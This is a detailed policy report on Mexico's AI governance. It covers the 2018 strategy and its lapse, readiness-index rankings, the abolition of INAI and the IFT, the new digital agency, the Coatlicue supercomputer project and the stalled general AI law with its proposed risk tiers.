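# Mexico's AI strategy, AI legislation and autonomous-weapons diplomacy

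## What AI strategy has Mexico had since 2018, at home and in international bodies?

In March 2018 Mexico became the first country in Latin America to launch a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Work on it largely stopped when the government changed that December, and as of December 2026 Mexico has no national AI strategy in force and no general AI law. Mexico has been more active abroad. It has accepted the main international texts on AI ethics and is one of seven states that have formally proposed negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

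The political calendar explains much of this. Mexican presidents serve one six-year term and can never run again. Three have held office since the strategy came out: Enrique Peña Nieto (until 30 November 2018), Andrés Manuel López Obrador (December 2018 to September 2024) and Claudia Sheinbaum (since 1 October 2024). López Obrador and Sheinbaum belong to the same party, Morena, which defeated Peña Nieto's party in July 2018. Each new president writes a new National Development Plan. A programme that rests on the president's office rather than a statute therefore needs the next president's support to continue.

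### The digital agenda and the two documents of 2018

Peña Nieto ran digital policy from the presidency, through the Coordination of the National Digital Strategy. Its most visible product was gob.mx, a single website for the federal government. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes Mexico, the portal gave access to 4,000 federal services and brought 5,336 government websites under one design standard. Citizens could also use it to make proposals and report corruption. Mexico placed among the top five members in the 2017 edition of the OECD's index of open government data, up from the top ten in a 2014 pilot. The OECD credited this to high-level political commitment, which might not outlast the election a year later.

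The AI work grew out of this agenda in 2017. The fullest account of it comes from two people who led it, Enrique Zapata on the government side and Constanza Gomez-Mont, who heads the Mexican organisation C Minds. By their telling, the Office of the President launched the strategy in March 2018, together with academics and civil society groups. Zapata and Gomez-Mont list five actions in it:

- set up a governance framework, through an AI subcommission that the Office of the President would lead, with seats for industry, civil society, academia and some local governments;
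- identify how industry uses AI and what it needs, a job for the chamber of telecommunications companies, and collect good practice within government;
- open the medium- and long-term recommendations of a separate policy report to public consultation;
- support Mexican leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20;
- promote continuity across administrations, by working towards an official national AI policy.

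This was a short programme for an administration with eight months left. By including the last action, the administration in effect admitted that the national policy did not yet exist.

The policy report in the third action, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*, is the document most often mistaken for the strategy. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, wrote it with C Minds. Malta Business Weekly dates it to June 2018 and says the British Embassy in Mexico commissioned it. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the Mexican and British governments commissioned it jointly, with money from the UK's Prosperity Fund. They also write that its assessment and recommendations were "in place" when the strategy came out in March, so the content must have circulated before the June publication.

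For the report, the two organisations reviewed AI policies in other countries, assessed Mexico's opportunities and needs, and gathered the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. They sorted their recommendations into five areas. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, gives the main items:

- **Governance and public services:** an AI steering group, and an Office for AI to support the strategy across government departments.
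- **Research and development:** a national AI research centre, closer ties between universities and industry, reform of intellectual property law, and a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data.
- **Skills and education:** training and certificates for civil servants, computational thinking in schools, more master's and doctoral places.
- **Data infrastructure:** open government data, datasets that represent the Mexican population, and updated privacy law.
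- **Ethics and regulation:** a review of competition law to take account of the value of data, and an AI ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks.

Mexico had been advised to create an AI office and an ethics council but had not decided to create them, so DataGovHub is wrong to present all of this as "Mexico's national AI strategy". Other writers have made similar mistakes. Zepeda (2019), in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, described implementation of the strategy as "an ongoing reality" eleven months after the government that launched it had left office.

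The report's best-known estimate is that automation could affect 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give a time frame of 15 years, but other accounts say 20, so it is safest to quote the figure without a firm date. Their word "exposed" matters more than the time frame, because a job counts as exposed if machines could do a meaningful part of it, even if the job would not disappear. *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, 2026) cites later World Bank and International Labour Organization estimates for Latin America, in which generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs, but only 2% to 5% risk full automation.

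### What survived the change of government

The Peña Nieto administration completed some of its list. It created the subcommission within an existing interministerial commission on electronic government. The subcommission, the digital strategy unit and the civil service ministry were responsible for the 2018 *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, which set out ethical principles for AI in the federal administration and a method for assessing a system's risks. Zapata and Gomez-Mont also credit the government with starting a UN working group of 34 countries and leading a regional one on emerging technologies.

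To keep the rest going after the election, the government and its partners founded a coalition, IA2030Mx, in 2018. It began with nine or ten institutions (accounts differ) and grew to more than 110, including companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. The idea was that a new president could not end a plan owned by many organisations simply by replacing the staff of one office. From late 2019 the coalition ran six working groups, chaired by C Minds, and the OECD dates the resulting document, the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial, to 2020.

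The six groups covered ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity; and Mexicans living abroad. The first five are close to the five areas of the June 2018 report. The agenda's stated aim was to use AI to make companies more competitive and narrow inequality, while limiting social and environmental harm. It was meant as an action plan for government, industry and academia, so the coalition depended on a government that had not asked for the plan.

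The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies shows how unclear it became who was responsible for the strategy. Its entry for the *Mexican National AI Agenda* describes an active national strategy whose objectives are the five actions of March 2018, almost word for word. It lists IA2030Mx and the economy ministry as responsible, and names "other actors" and the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) for implementation. ANIA is a forum convened from the Senate in 2023, and it published its own agenda in 2024. Neither ANIA nor the IA2030Mx coalition can give instructions to a ministry. The listed budget is €120,000 a year, which might pay for a small secretariat but would not pay for a research centre.

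López Obrador's government had a digital strategy, but its early plans did not include AI policy. Advisers to the IFT, then the autonomous telecommunications regulator, reviewed the key actions that the presidency's digital unit had announced in 2018 for planning the strategy and found none that provided for designing or carrying out AI policy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that much of the government's digital work "took a halt with a shift in policy priorities".

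In broad terms, the international work proposed in 2018 continued, mostly through the foreign ministry, and civil society took over consultation and drafting. The government never issued the official national policy. The 2018 proposals also included an Office for AI and a steering group, but the OECD's 2026 *Digital Government Outlook* records that Mexico reported neither a national AI strategy nor a dedicated oversight body for the assessment period, though initiatives were under development. Mexico also reported no strategy for digital talent in the public sector, an area the proposed civil service training would have covered. The recommendation to review privacy rules was addressed to INAI, the autonomous data protection institute, which the state has since abolished.

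Zapata and Gomez-Mont, who helped build the strategy, accept that some may see the halt as a setback, but insist that Mexico remained one of the few countries with an official roadmap, that the coalition was "stronger than ever", and that other governments could use the Mexican case as a blueprint. CAF's *Mexico*, a June 2020 policy brief from the Development Bank of Latin America, openly presents this history as the recollections of the initiative's leaders. Their evidence on what happened in 2017 and 2018 is valuable, but their view of its lasting effect deserves more caution because both had a stake in it and were writing only about 18 months into the new administration.

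Later outside assessments were less favorable. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, judged in 2024 that efforts to write a national strategy had stalled and that other countries were overtaking Mexico, although it credited expert groups with continuing to produce recommendations. In March 2026, Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues, economists at Mexico's national university, found that Mexico had good data availability by regional standards but lacked a comprehensive strategy and continuity in digital policy. According to Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*, a later British Embassy document again advised Mexico to adopt a national AI strategy and to create an agency for digital development, innovation and AI. Sheinbaum's government created a digital agency, the ATDT, but has not produced a strategy.

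### The fall from 22nd to 68th

To support its argument, the Wilson Center wrote that Mexico had fallen from 22nd place in 2018 to 68th in 2023 in the Government AI Readiness Index, published by Oxford Insights, the firm that co-wrote the June 2018 report. The statistic appears often in Mexican debates, but it is much weaker evidence of a collapse than it seems.

IoT Tech News (2017) covered the first Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index in December 2017, and the second came out in 2019, so there was no 2018 edition. The first ranked only OECD members. Robbins (2019) counted 159 countries added in the second edition, which ranked 194, so the first must have ranked 35. Mexico's 22nd place was therefore below the middle of the table. In the second edition, Miller and Stirling (2019) declined to compare the two rankings because both the scope and the method had changed.

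| Edition | Governments ranked | Indicators | Mexico's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 35 | 9 | 22nd (as usually quoted) |
| 2019 | 194 | 11 | 32nd |
| 2023 | 193 | 39 | 68th |
| 2025 | 195 | 69 | 77th |

On the raw numbers, Mexico's best ranking was in 2019, in the top sixth of the world, partly because it had an AI strategy. Miller and Stirling used 11 equally weighted indicators, each worth at most one point, and one was whether a country had a national AI strategy. Mexico scored 6.664 in total. If that included the full point for its strategy, Mexico would have come 53rd without it, just behind Cyprus. Miller and Stirling also left gaps in the data unfilled, which lowered the scores of countries that international datasets cover poorly and probably improved Mexico's rank.

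Following the original 35 countries through the later editions gives a fairer comparison. Among them, Mexico ranked 22nd in 2017 and 26th in 2019. In the 2025 edition it came last of the 35, four places below Slovakia in the world table. The method changed between editions, so the exact positions mean little, but the change in method can't easily explain the decline. Mexico did lose ground against its peers, mostly after 2019, though the popular version of the statistic misstates how much.

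The 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), exists in two versions, and only the one of January 2026 has the correct scores. It also rests on a new question. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services; this one asks how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Mexico's scores out of 100 are uneven:

| Pillar | Mexico | Brazil | Chile |
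|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 35.00 | 88.00 | 92.50 |
| Governance | 67.64 | 78.18 | 53.54 |
| AI infrastructure | 52.10 | 65.50 | 57.77 |
| Public sector adoption | 66.11 | 94.78 | 70.76 |
| Development and diffusion | 34.07 | 46.57 | 45.26 |
| Resilience | 32.22 | 67.88 | 56.46 |

Policy capacity covers whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, puts resources behind it and cooperates internationally. Mexico's lack of a strategy is most evident in this score, which is 57.5 points below Chile's, although Mexico scores higher than Chile on governance. Overall, Mexico ranks eighth in Latin America and the Caribbean, behind Ecuador.

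ILIA (2024), a separate regional index compiled by Chile's national AI centre, gives a similar result. Mexico's overall score rose, but it slipped one place to sixth in Latin America because several neighbours improved faster. Its scores for research and adoption rose by 43 and 50 points respectively, though it still had no national strategy or policy.

### What Mexico has accepted abroad

Mexico's record has been steadier internationally than at home, probably because its international commitments contain few requirements that a government could be shown to have broken. None of the commitments described below is a treaty.

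The earliest is the OECD Recommendation on AI of May 2019. According to the OECD, 42 countries adopted it at the start, including all 36 members at the time (Mexico among them) and six non-members. Under its five principles, trustworthy AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Its five recommendations to governments range from funding research and building digital infrastructure to preparing workers and cooperating across borders. The text is not legally binding, but members are expected to make a serious effort to follow it. In June 2019 it became the basis of the G20's AI principles, so Mexico, as a G20 member, has in effect endorsed it twice.

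In June 2020 Mexico became one of the 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which brought together government-nominated experts to work on subjects such as responsible AI, data governance and the future of work. Members supported the OECD principles and nominated experts. Mexico joined under López Obrador, whose government had no AI strategy at home. The foreign ministry nominated Mexican experts from 2020 to 2024, and a group of them used the position to address their own government. *Hacia una política soberana de inteligencia artificial centrada en derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) sets out their recommendations for a sovereign AI policy centred on human rights. In July 2024 the members merged GPAI with the OECD's own AI work, under the GPAI name. Mexico kept its seat because it belongs to both GPAI and the OECD.

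The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021, goes into more detail. It calls on governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems and says nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is also voluntary, but it comes with a practical tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a country's laws, society, science and education, economy and technical infrastructure.

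UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico ends with recommendations for drafting a national strategy. The version hosted by UN Mexico starts with a map of the AI ecosystem, which covers much of the same ground as the second action of March 2018, then moves to the legal framework and the design of institutions. A July 2024 release distributed by Public (2024) mentions further proposals, including a single digital identity system under an autonomous body and an open data policy that goes beyond open government. UNESCO's methodology also guided the agenda that ANIA presented that year. Of all Mexico's international commitments, the one with UNESCO has had the clearest effect on policy drafting at home, but its effect has not gone beyond drafting.

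Regional summits carry even less weight. In October 2023, the Chilean government, UNESCO and CAF brought Latin American and Caribbean ministers to Santiago, where 20 governments signed a declaration on the need to act early on the opportunities and risks of AI. A second summit followed in Montevideo a year later. The region has 33 states, so a regional declaration does not prove that any particular state, including Mexico, has made a commitment, and signing one creates no legal obligation.

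In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in which Mexico has observer status, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. States outside Europe may join, and Iida and colleagues report that Uruguay was the first Latin American country to sign.

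## Who makes and oversees federal AI policy under President Sheinbaum?

The digital agency, ATDT (Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones), and the science ministry, Secihti, make most federal AI policy under President Sheinbaum. Both are part of her cabinet. The 2024 laws that created them did not mention AI. Until 2025, two autonomous institutes, INAI for personal data and the IFT for telecommunications, could overrule the government on matters close to AI. Bodies inside the executive now hold most of the institutes' powers.

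### The digital agency and the science ministry

Congress created the ATDT by amending the law that organises the federal government. The official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2024), published the decree on 28 November 2024. Despite its name, the agency ranks as a ministry, and a later telecommunications bill in the Senado de la República's records describes it as a "Secretaría de Estado". It absorbed the presidency's digital strategy unit and started work on 1 January 2025. The next president can replace its head at once but cannot abolish it without Congress, so it is better protected than the 2018 strategy was.

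José Antonio Peña Merino, who ran Mexico City's digital agency when Sheinbaum was mayor, heads the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT). The 2024 decree requires the Senate to ratify the anticorruption minister but not the head of the ATDT.

Several of the agency's powers cover the federal government's own use of AI. The ATDT writes policy on digital government and data analysis, sets rules for buying technology and software, gives a technical opinion on purchases, and must approve whoever runs information technology in each ministry. It could set conditions if the tax authority wanted to buy a fraud-detection model, for example, but it could not use these powers to fine a private company over an unsafe chatbot. A law published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2025) on 16 July 2025 also made the ATDT the national authority for simplifying and digitising government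 procedures, with counterparts in states and municipalities. Several bills would create an AI agency or name a regulator, but none is law as of December 2026.

Secihti, under Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, sets national science policy, oversees research infrastructure, funds postgraduate study and coordinates most public research centres. Its mandate also includes policies for the ethical use of information technology. Broadly, the ATDT handles the government's data and purchasing rules and Secihti handles research, although the 2024 decree moved one research centre, INFOTEC, to the ATDT. Either body could plausibly claim the authority to write a national AI strategy, but neither has written one.

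### How the state abolished INAI and the IFT

Both institutes had a place in the constitution, and their commissioners served fixed terms and did not answer to the president. Removing them took a constitutional amendment followed by ordinary laws:

1. López Obrador proposed the amendment in February 2024. Congress passed it that November, most state legislatures ratified it, and the gazette published it on 20 December 2024. It abolished seven autonomous bodies in all.
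2. On 20 March 2025 the gazette published new laws on transparency, on personal data held by public bodies and on personal data held by companies. INAI ceased to exist the next day.
3. In April 2025 Sheinbaum sent the Senate a telecommunications bill that would have handed the regulator's powers to the ATDT itself. It also contained an article that would have let the agency block digital platforms. After an outcry, senators dropped that article and added a separate commission, the CRT (Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones).
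4. The revised text was before the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, on 1 July, and became law on 16 July 2025. The IFT carried on until the CRT's commissioners took office that October.

| Power | Before | Now | Who picks the leadership now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals over access to federal government information | INAI | Transparencia para el Pueblo, a body inside the anticorruption ministry | The president nominates the minister, and the Senate ratifies |
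| Protection of personal data held by the federal government and by companies | INAI | The anticorruption ministry | As above |
| Telecommunications licences, spectrum and technical rules | IFT | CRT, a body inside the ATDT | The president proposes five commissioners, and the Senate ratifies |
| Competition cases in telecommunications | IFT | National Antimonopoly Commission | The president proposes five commissioners, and the Senate ratifies |

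Congress, the courts and the states have their own internal authorities for data and transparency, so the federal ministry does not cover everyone INAI once did.

The old rules gave the president less control over appointments. The Senate chose INAI's commissioners, though the president could object, and candidates for the IFT had to pass an exam before the president could propose them. But when the Senate left seats empty in 2023, INAI lacked a quorum and could not decide cases for months.

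### One case, before and after

Suppose a patient of the Mexican Social Security Institute (IMSS), the largest public health provider, wants to complain about waiting months for a specialist. An automated booking system gave her low priority because it mixed her record with someone else's. The case is hypothetical, but the government is working on software to optimise IMSS appointments.

Before March 2025, she would have started with IMSS. The law let her see her data, have errors corrected, and object to automated processing that seriously affected her without human involvement. IMSS had 20 working days to answer. If it refused or ignored her, she could appeal to INAI, whose ruling bound IMSS. If INAI also turned her down, she could ask a federal judge for an *amparo*, an order protecting her constitutional rights.

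Today she has the same rights and starts with the same request to IMSS. Her appeal then goes to the anticorruption ministry, whose minister serves the president who also appoints the head of IMSS. Her next step is the *amparo*, so a judge is the first person outside the executive to look at her case. Mexico began electing its federal judges by popular vote in June 2025, and critics expect elected judges to be less willing to rule against the governing party.

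Neither INAI nor the ministry could move her up the queue or pay her compensation. For that she would have to complain to IMSS, claim damages from the state, or go to the National Human Rights Commission, whose recommendations are not binding. No AI law gives her a right to a full account of how the booking model works, and none did before. The 2025 law on data held by companies is an improvement on paper, because it added a right to object to automated decisions, which had previously applied only to public bodies.

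### The case for abolition and the case against

The government gave three reasons for the reform: the institutes cost too much, duplicated work that ministries could do, and served private interests.

The savings are small, because INAI's budget was about 1 billion pesos a year and the ministry now has to pay for at least part of the same work. The duplication argument seems weaker to me than it sounds, because any appeal needs a second body that can overrule the first.

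In 2014 the IFT declared Carlos Slim's América Móvil dominant and imposed special rules on it, which suggests that the largest telecommunications company had not captured its regulator. Capture is still a fair worry with any telecommunications regulator, because a few large companies have so much at stake.

Digital-rights groups such as R3D (Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales) object that the government now judges complaints against itself. In 2021 Congress ordered a national register of mobile phone users that would have included biometric data. INAI, which was independent of the government, challenged the register before the Supreme Court, which struck it down in April 2022. A ministry is very unlikely to sue over a policy of the president it serves. R3D also criticised the 2025 telecommunications law for still requiring phone companies to store records of users' communications and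 make them available to the authorities.

The trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada (USMCA) also constrains Mexico, though less than the debate often implies. Its telecommunications chapter requires a regulator that is independent of telecommunications suppliers, has no financial interest or management role in any of them, and treats them all impartially. The CRT has technical independence by law, but it is part of the ATDT, and the 2024 decree also put the state body that promotes telecommunications investment under the ATDT. The federal government owns an internet provider and controls a wholesale mobile network, so a trading partner could argue that the regulator is too close to a competitor. The agreement requires a legal framework for personal data but not an autonomous data authority, so it gives little support to those who want INAI restored.

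### Coatlicue, the planned supercomputer

The government's largest AI-related project is Coatlicue, a public supercomputer. Secihti (2025) announced it on 26 November 2025, with a public investment of about 6 billion pesos, 14,480 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and an estimated speed of 314 petaflops. One petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. The Dallas Express put the cost at $326.6 million and reported that Mexico's fastest existing system runs at 2.3 petaflops and Brazil's Pegaso, the regional leader, at 42.

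The budget comes to about 414,000 pesos ($22,600) per processor, which also has to cover a share of the cabinets, cooling and network. A top Nvidia processor alone cost roughly $25,000 or more in 2025, so the budget looks tight unless the government buys cheaper chips or finds more money.

The same division gives 21.7 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) per processor. Secihti did not state the numerical precision of the 314 petaflops, meaning the number of bits used for each value, but it is probably 64 bits, known as double precision or FP64. Recent data-centre chips built for scientific work reach tens of teraflops at that precision and hundreds at 16 bits. Weather models and other simulations often need 64 bits, while AI models mostly use 16 or fewer, which lets the same chip run many times faster.

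MareNostrum 5, the Barcelona supercomputer that Mexican teams already use, also has a published peak of 314 petaflops in double precision, using only about 4,480 GPUs and a large bank of ordinary processors. Mexican officials may have taken that speed as their target. If so, Mexico's GPU count is hard to explain, because far fewer chips of the Barcelona type would be enough. Until the government publishes a full specification, 314 petaflops is best read as a goal.

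Mexico's national university has given clearer specifications for a much smaller machine. In April 2026, UNAM (2026) said it had started buying a cluster with at least 3 FP64 petaflops, 5 petabytes of storage and liquid cooling that uses no water. Coatlicue would be about 100 times as fast if its figure is also FP64. UNAM's cluster would still be faster than the fastest system The Dallas Express found in Mexico, which runs at 2.3 petaflops.

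Coatlicue's schedule has slipped repeatedly:

| Date of statement | What officials or the press reported |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Construction to begin in January 2026; the whole project to take 24 months |
| June 2026 | Site chosen; work to begin in August and take up to two years |
| 11 September 2026 | Construction to begin before the end of 2026 |
| 5 October 2026 | Soil studies and permits under way |

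The January start comes from The Dallas Express. Riviera Maya News' *Mexico unveils Coatlicue, Latin America's most powerful supercomputer* reported that a committee would choose the site in January. The choice came on 5 June, when Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026) named the Zacatenco campus of the Instituto Politécnico Nacional (IPN) in Mexico City. The August date comes from Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora "Coatlicue"* (2026), and the ATDT's September promise comes from SinEmbargo's *"Coatlicue" comenzará a construirse este año* (2026).

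The October update comes from a radio interview with Jorge Luis Pérez, the ATDT's infrastructure coordinator, reported in *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026). Pérez placed the machine at Cinvestav, a research centre in the same Zacatenco area, so even the exact plot is uncertain. He also said the agency had arranged to work with the state power company and the grid operator on electricity supply. As of December 2026, the Coatlicue project has a site, a committee and preparatory studies but no working computer.

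Data protection matters here because of the supercomputer's planned uses, which El Economista's *La supercomputadora Coatlicue estará en la unidad Zacatenco del IPN* (2026) lists as weather forecasting, water and crop planning, oil exploration, clinical data and the detection of tax evasion. Pérez spoke of checking 41 billion invoices for signs of fraud. The technical committee includes Secihti, the ATDT, universities and research centres, with advisers from bodies such as the navy, IMSS and the tax authority. Secihti's list of members and advisers does not include the anticorruption ministry, which is now responsible for protecting personal data.

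### Barcelona, the national cluster and training

Some of the work has begun without the new supercomputer. Secihti's *México avanza en la construcción de la Supercomputadora más grande* (2025) describes a memorandum of 19 November 2025 between INFOTEC, another public research centre called IPICYT, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which provided for a Mexican unit inside the Spanish centre from 2026. According to El Economista, Mexican teams have used the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer since March 2026 to process weather and climate data, and it should complete in hours calculations that take weeks in Mexico. The unit is also developing the IMSS appointment software and, with the tax authority, a way to detect fake invoices. This is the most concrete result of the computing plan so far, but its dependence on a foreign machine fits poorly with the government's goal of technological sovereignty.

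Secihti and the ATDT signed a letter of intent on 18 June 2026 for a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI (Secihti, 2026). Nine universities and research centres joined, including UNAM, Cinvestav, the mathematics centre CIMAT and the universities of Guadalajara and Sonora. They intend to share existing equipment and expertise, and UNAM's rector said the letter proposes expanding computing resources on the basis of scientific merit and expected impact. Secihti's announcement does not include a budget for the cluster.

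The ATDT also announced a public AI training centre in 2025, with INFOTEC and the Tecnológico Nacional de México, a network of public technical colleges. The centre aimed to enrol 10,000 students, but that target is a poor guide to how many will finish or find work in the field. The promised national AI laboratory does not appear in the ATDT's founding decree or in the June 2026 announcements on Coatlicue and the cluster, so there is little basis for counting it as an existing institution.

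### Researchers, data centres and civil society

Mexico has a respectable academic base in AI. UNAM, CIMAT, Cinvestav and the private Tecnológico de Monterrey all do AI research, and the IPN's Center for Computing Research has long worked on language processing. Two of that centre's researchers, Marco Antonio Ramírez Salinas and Luis Alfonso Villa Vargas, coordinate the technical side of Coatlicue, according to the IPN. The main shortage is computing power, so even a 3-petaflop cluster is notable.

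Private companies have moved much faster than the government. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services all opened cloud regions in the central state of Querétaro between May 2024 and January 2025. Amazon pledged more than $5 billion over 15 years, about 15 times the budget for Coatlicue. In September 2025, the US developer CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in Querétaro. These sites handle ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and foreign firms own most of the computing power.

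Querétaro is dry and had a severe drought in 2024. Residents and environmental groups say the state and the companies disclose too little about how much water the data centres use. The companies and the state government answer that modern closed-loop cooling needs very little. Both sides could be right, because a closed system saves water on site but can use more electricity, and power stations may need water too. Electricity is probably the tighter limit, because the region lacks transmission capacity and some operators have relied on gas generators while waiting for a grid connection. The water authority, the power company, the grid operator and local governments decide these disputes. The ATDT's founding powers give it no say over a private data centre's water or power.

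Mexican civil society is strongest on rights. R3D works on surveillance and privacy, and C Minds, which helped write the 2018 proposals, works on AI ethics and public policy. Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey, who was lead author on the 2024 recommendations for a sovereign AI policy, studies how AI affects women and communities with little power over technology. There is little work on AI safety in the narrower sense of keeping very capable systems under human control. Mexico does not appear to have an established research institute devoted to it and was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024.

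## Why does Mexico still have no general AI law?

Members of Congress have filed many AI bills, but the governing coalition has not united behind any of them. The Senate's AI commission also wants to amend the constitution first, because a general law binds every level of government and divides powers between the federation and the states. As of early December 2026, Congress has voted on neither the amendment nor the law.

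### ANIA and its agenda

Alejandra Lagunes, a senator for the Green Party (PVEM), convened ANIA in 2023. She had run Peña Nieto's digital strategy unit and knew the 2018 work well. ANIA brought together people from government, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations, and held six working sessions on what a new law should contain.

Vocero reports that Lagunes drew three themes from the sessions: ethics, human rights and innovation. Ethics included responsibility for how people develop and use AI, the integrity of data, and transparency about algorithms. According to Vocero, she called at the sixth session for a "Mexican regulatory model" that would still draw on other countries' experience. She also said the next government would have to include innovation in its National Development Plan and support education and research.

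The result was a proposed national AI agenda for 2024 to 2030, presented in the Senate in May 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election. Under the agenda, the state would put people first and respect human rights when developing and using AI. Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credits the agenda to INAI, whose commissioners led the presentation, but the OECD names ANIA as coordinator, in collaboration with UNESCO. The OECD is probably right, since UNESCO thanked Lagunes and the ANIA team in the readiness assessment hosted by UN Mexico.

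The agenda was not binding, and Lagunes's term ended that August. In the new Senate, a special commission took over the subject. Its chair is Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI, Peña Nieto's party, which is now a small opposition party.

### At least eight comprehensive proposals

Between November 2023 and February 2026, legislators filed at least six bills for a stand-alone AI law and two for a constitutional reform on AI. Many more AI bills would change only a clause or two of an existing law. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) mentions one such bill from 10 March 2026 on AI-generated content.

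Madero (2023) filed the earliest of the eight bills, the *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, in the Senate, arguing that AI systems imitate human thought but cannot tell good from evil. Guerra Mena (2025) followed in the Senate with the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, and Ruiz Ruiz (2026) with the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. Four more bills appear in the lower house's official record, the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025).

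| Date | Sponsor | Proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Senator Gustavo Madero | Law on the use of AI | Madero |
| February 2024 | Senator Ricardo Monreal (Morena) | Federal AI law | El Economista |
| 30 April 2025 | Deputy Gabriela Jiménez and other Morena deputies | Federal law on ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| 6 August 2025 | Deputy Eruviel Ávila | Constitutional reform on AI and emerging technologies | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
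| 17 September 2025 | Deputy Óscar Bautista (PVEM) | General law on ethical and technological development | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| 3 December 2025 | Senator Juanita Guerra (PVEM) | General law for the public and private sectors | Guerra Mena |
| 9 December 2025 | Deputy Hugo Gutiérrez Arroyo | Constitutional reform of articles 6 and 73 | Gaceta Parlamentaria |
| 11 February 2026 | Senator Karina Ruiz (Morena) | National AI law | Ruiz Ruiz |

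Most bills in Mexico get no further than committee. Each chamber sends a new bill to one or more committees and normally votes only after they have reported on it. Committees can extend their deadlines and often miss them. The first two bills in the table also date from a legislature that ended in August 2024. A bill loses its main advocate when its sponsor leaves the chamber.

Party politics makes this worse, because Zapata Bello needs votes from Morena and its allies, the PVEM and the Labour Party (PT), whose members keep filing their own bills. Guerra is the secretary of his commission and Ruiz spoke for Morena when the commission approved its work plan, yet both filed separate AI laws while the commission was still drafting one. Other committees have little reason to advance any of these bills while a broader one is supposedly coming.

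Deputies in the lower house are working on two further efforts. In June 2026, according to La Verdad's *Morena impulsa ley de IA* (2026), Jiménez said Morena deputies would combine existing proposals, including those by Monreal and Ávila, into one law. The law would leave final decisions to humans and require that people be told when AI-based decisions affect them. Jiménez had not yet decided on the penalties. Deputies Patricia Mercado, of the opposition Movimiento Ciudadano (MC), and Mariana Benítez, of Morena, are preparing another bill.

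### Does Congress need a new power?

Article 73 of the constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, and AI is not among them. Article 124 leaves the states any power that the constitution does not expressly give to the federation. Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, argues that the states can therefore claim room to pass their own AI laws. Mexico might end up with 31 definitions of AI, and different authorities and penalties, for systems that operate across state borders. Vocero reports that Senator Yeidckol Polevnsky of the PT also wanted a general law before each state wrote its own.

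The commission's July 2025 working document proposes to deal with this by amending article 3, which covers education and the right to benefit from science and technology, and article 73. The change to article 73 would give Congress express power over AI and let it divide duties between the federation and the states. Congress would pass the general law only after the amendment.

A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the members present in each chamber, then approval by at least 17 of the 32 state legislatures. Zapata Bello's party falls far short of these numbers. Morena and its allies have roughly two thirds of both chambers and control most state legislatures, so they can pass an amendment if they stay united. In September 2024 they passed a reform of the whole judiciary, which was published 11 days after the lower house voted for it. The lack of a push from the president therefore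 explains the delay better than the threshold does.

There is also a reasonable legal argument that Congress doesn't need the amendment. Article 73 already lets it legislate on commerce, labour, telecommunications, information technology and personal data held by companies. Since 2019 it has also let Congress legislate on science, technology and innovation and set general rules for coordination between levels of government, which is close to what the commission wants to add. Ruiz's bill relies on existing powers, since its decree would issue a law without amending the constitution.

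This argument works well for rules on companies and federal agencies. It is weaker for rules on how state police use facial recognition, because the federal and state governments share policing powers and such rules have little connection to innovation policy. A constitutional amendment would reduce the risk that the Supreme Court strikes down part of the law.

But it would not guarantee a law. In February 2012 Mexico added a right to water to its constitution and gave Congress 360 days to pass a general water law, which Congress did not pass until December 2025.

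### What the main drafts would do

The commission's document sorts AI systems by risk. El Economista names two prohibited uses, cognitive manipulation and social scoring. The tiers closely resemble those of the European Union's AI Act, so the other examples below come from that law. A Mexican law might classify them differently.

| Tier | Rule in the July 2025 document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ban | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
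| High risk | Stronger controls | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Transparency duties | A chatbot that must tell users it is a machine |
| Minimal impact | Only the general rules for the activity | A spam filter |

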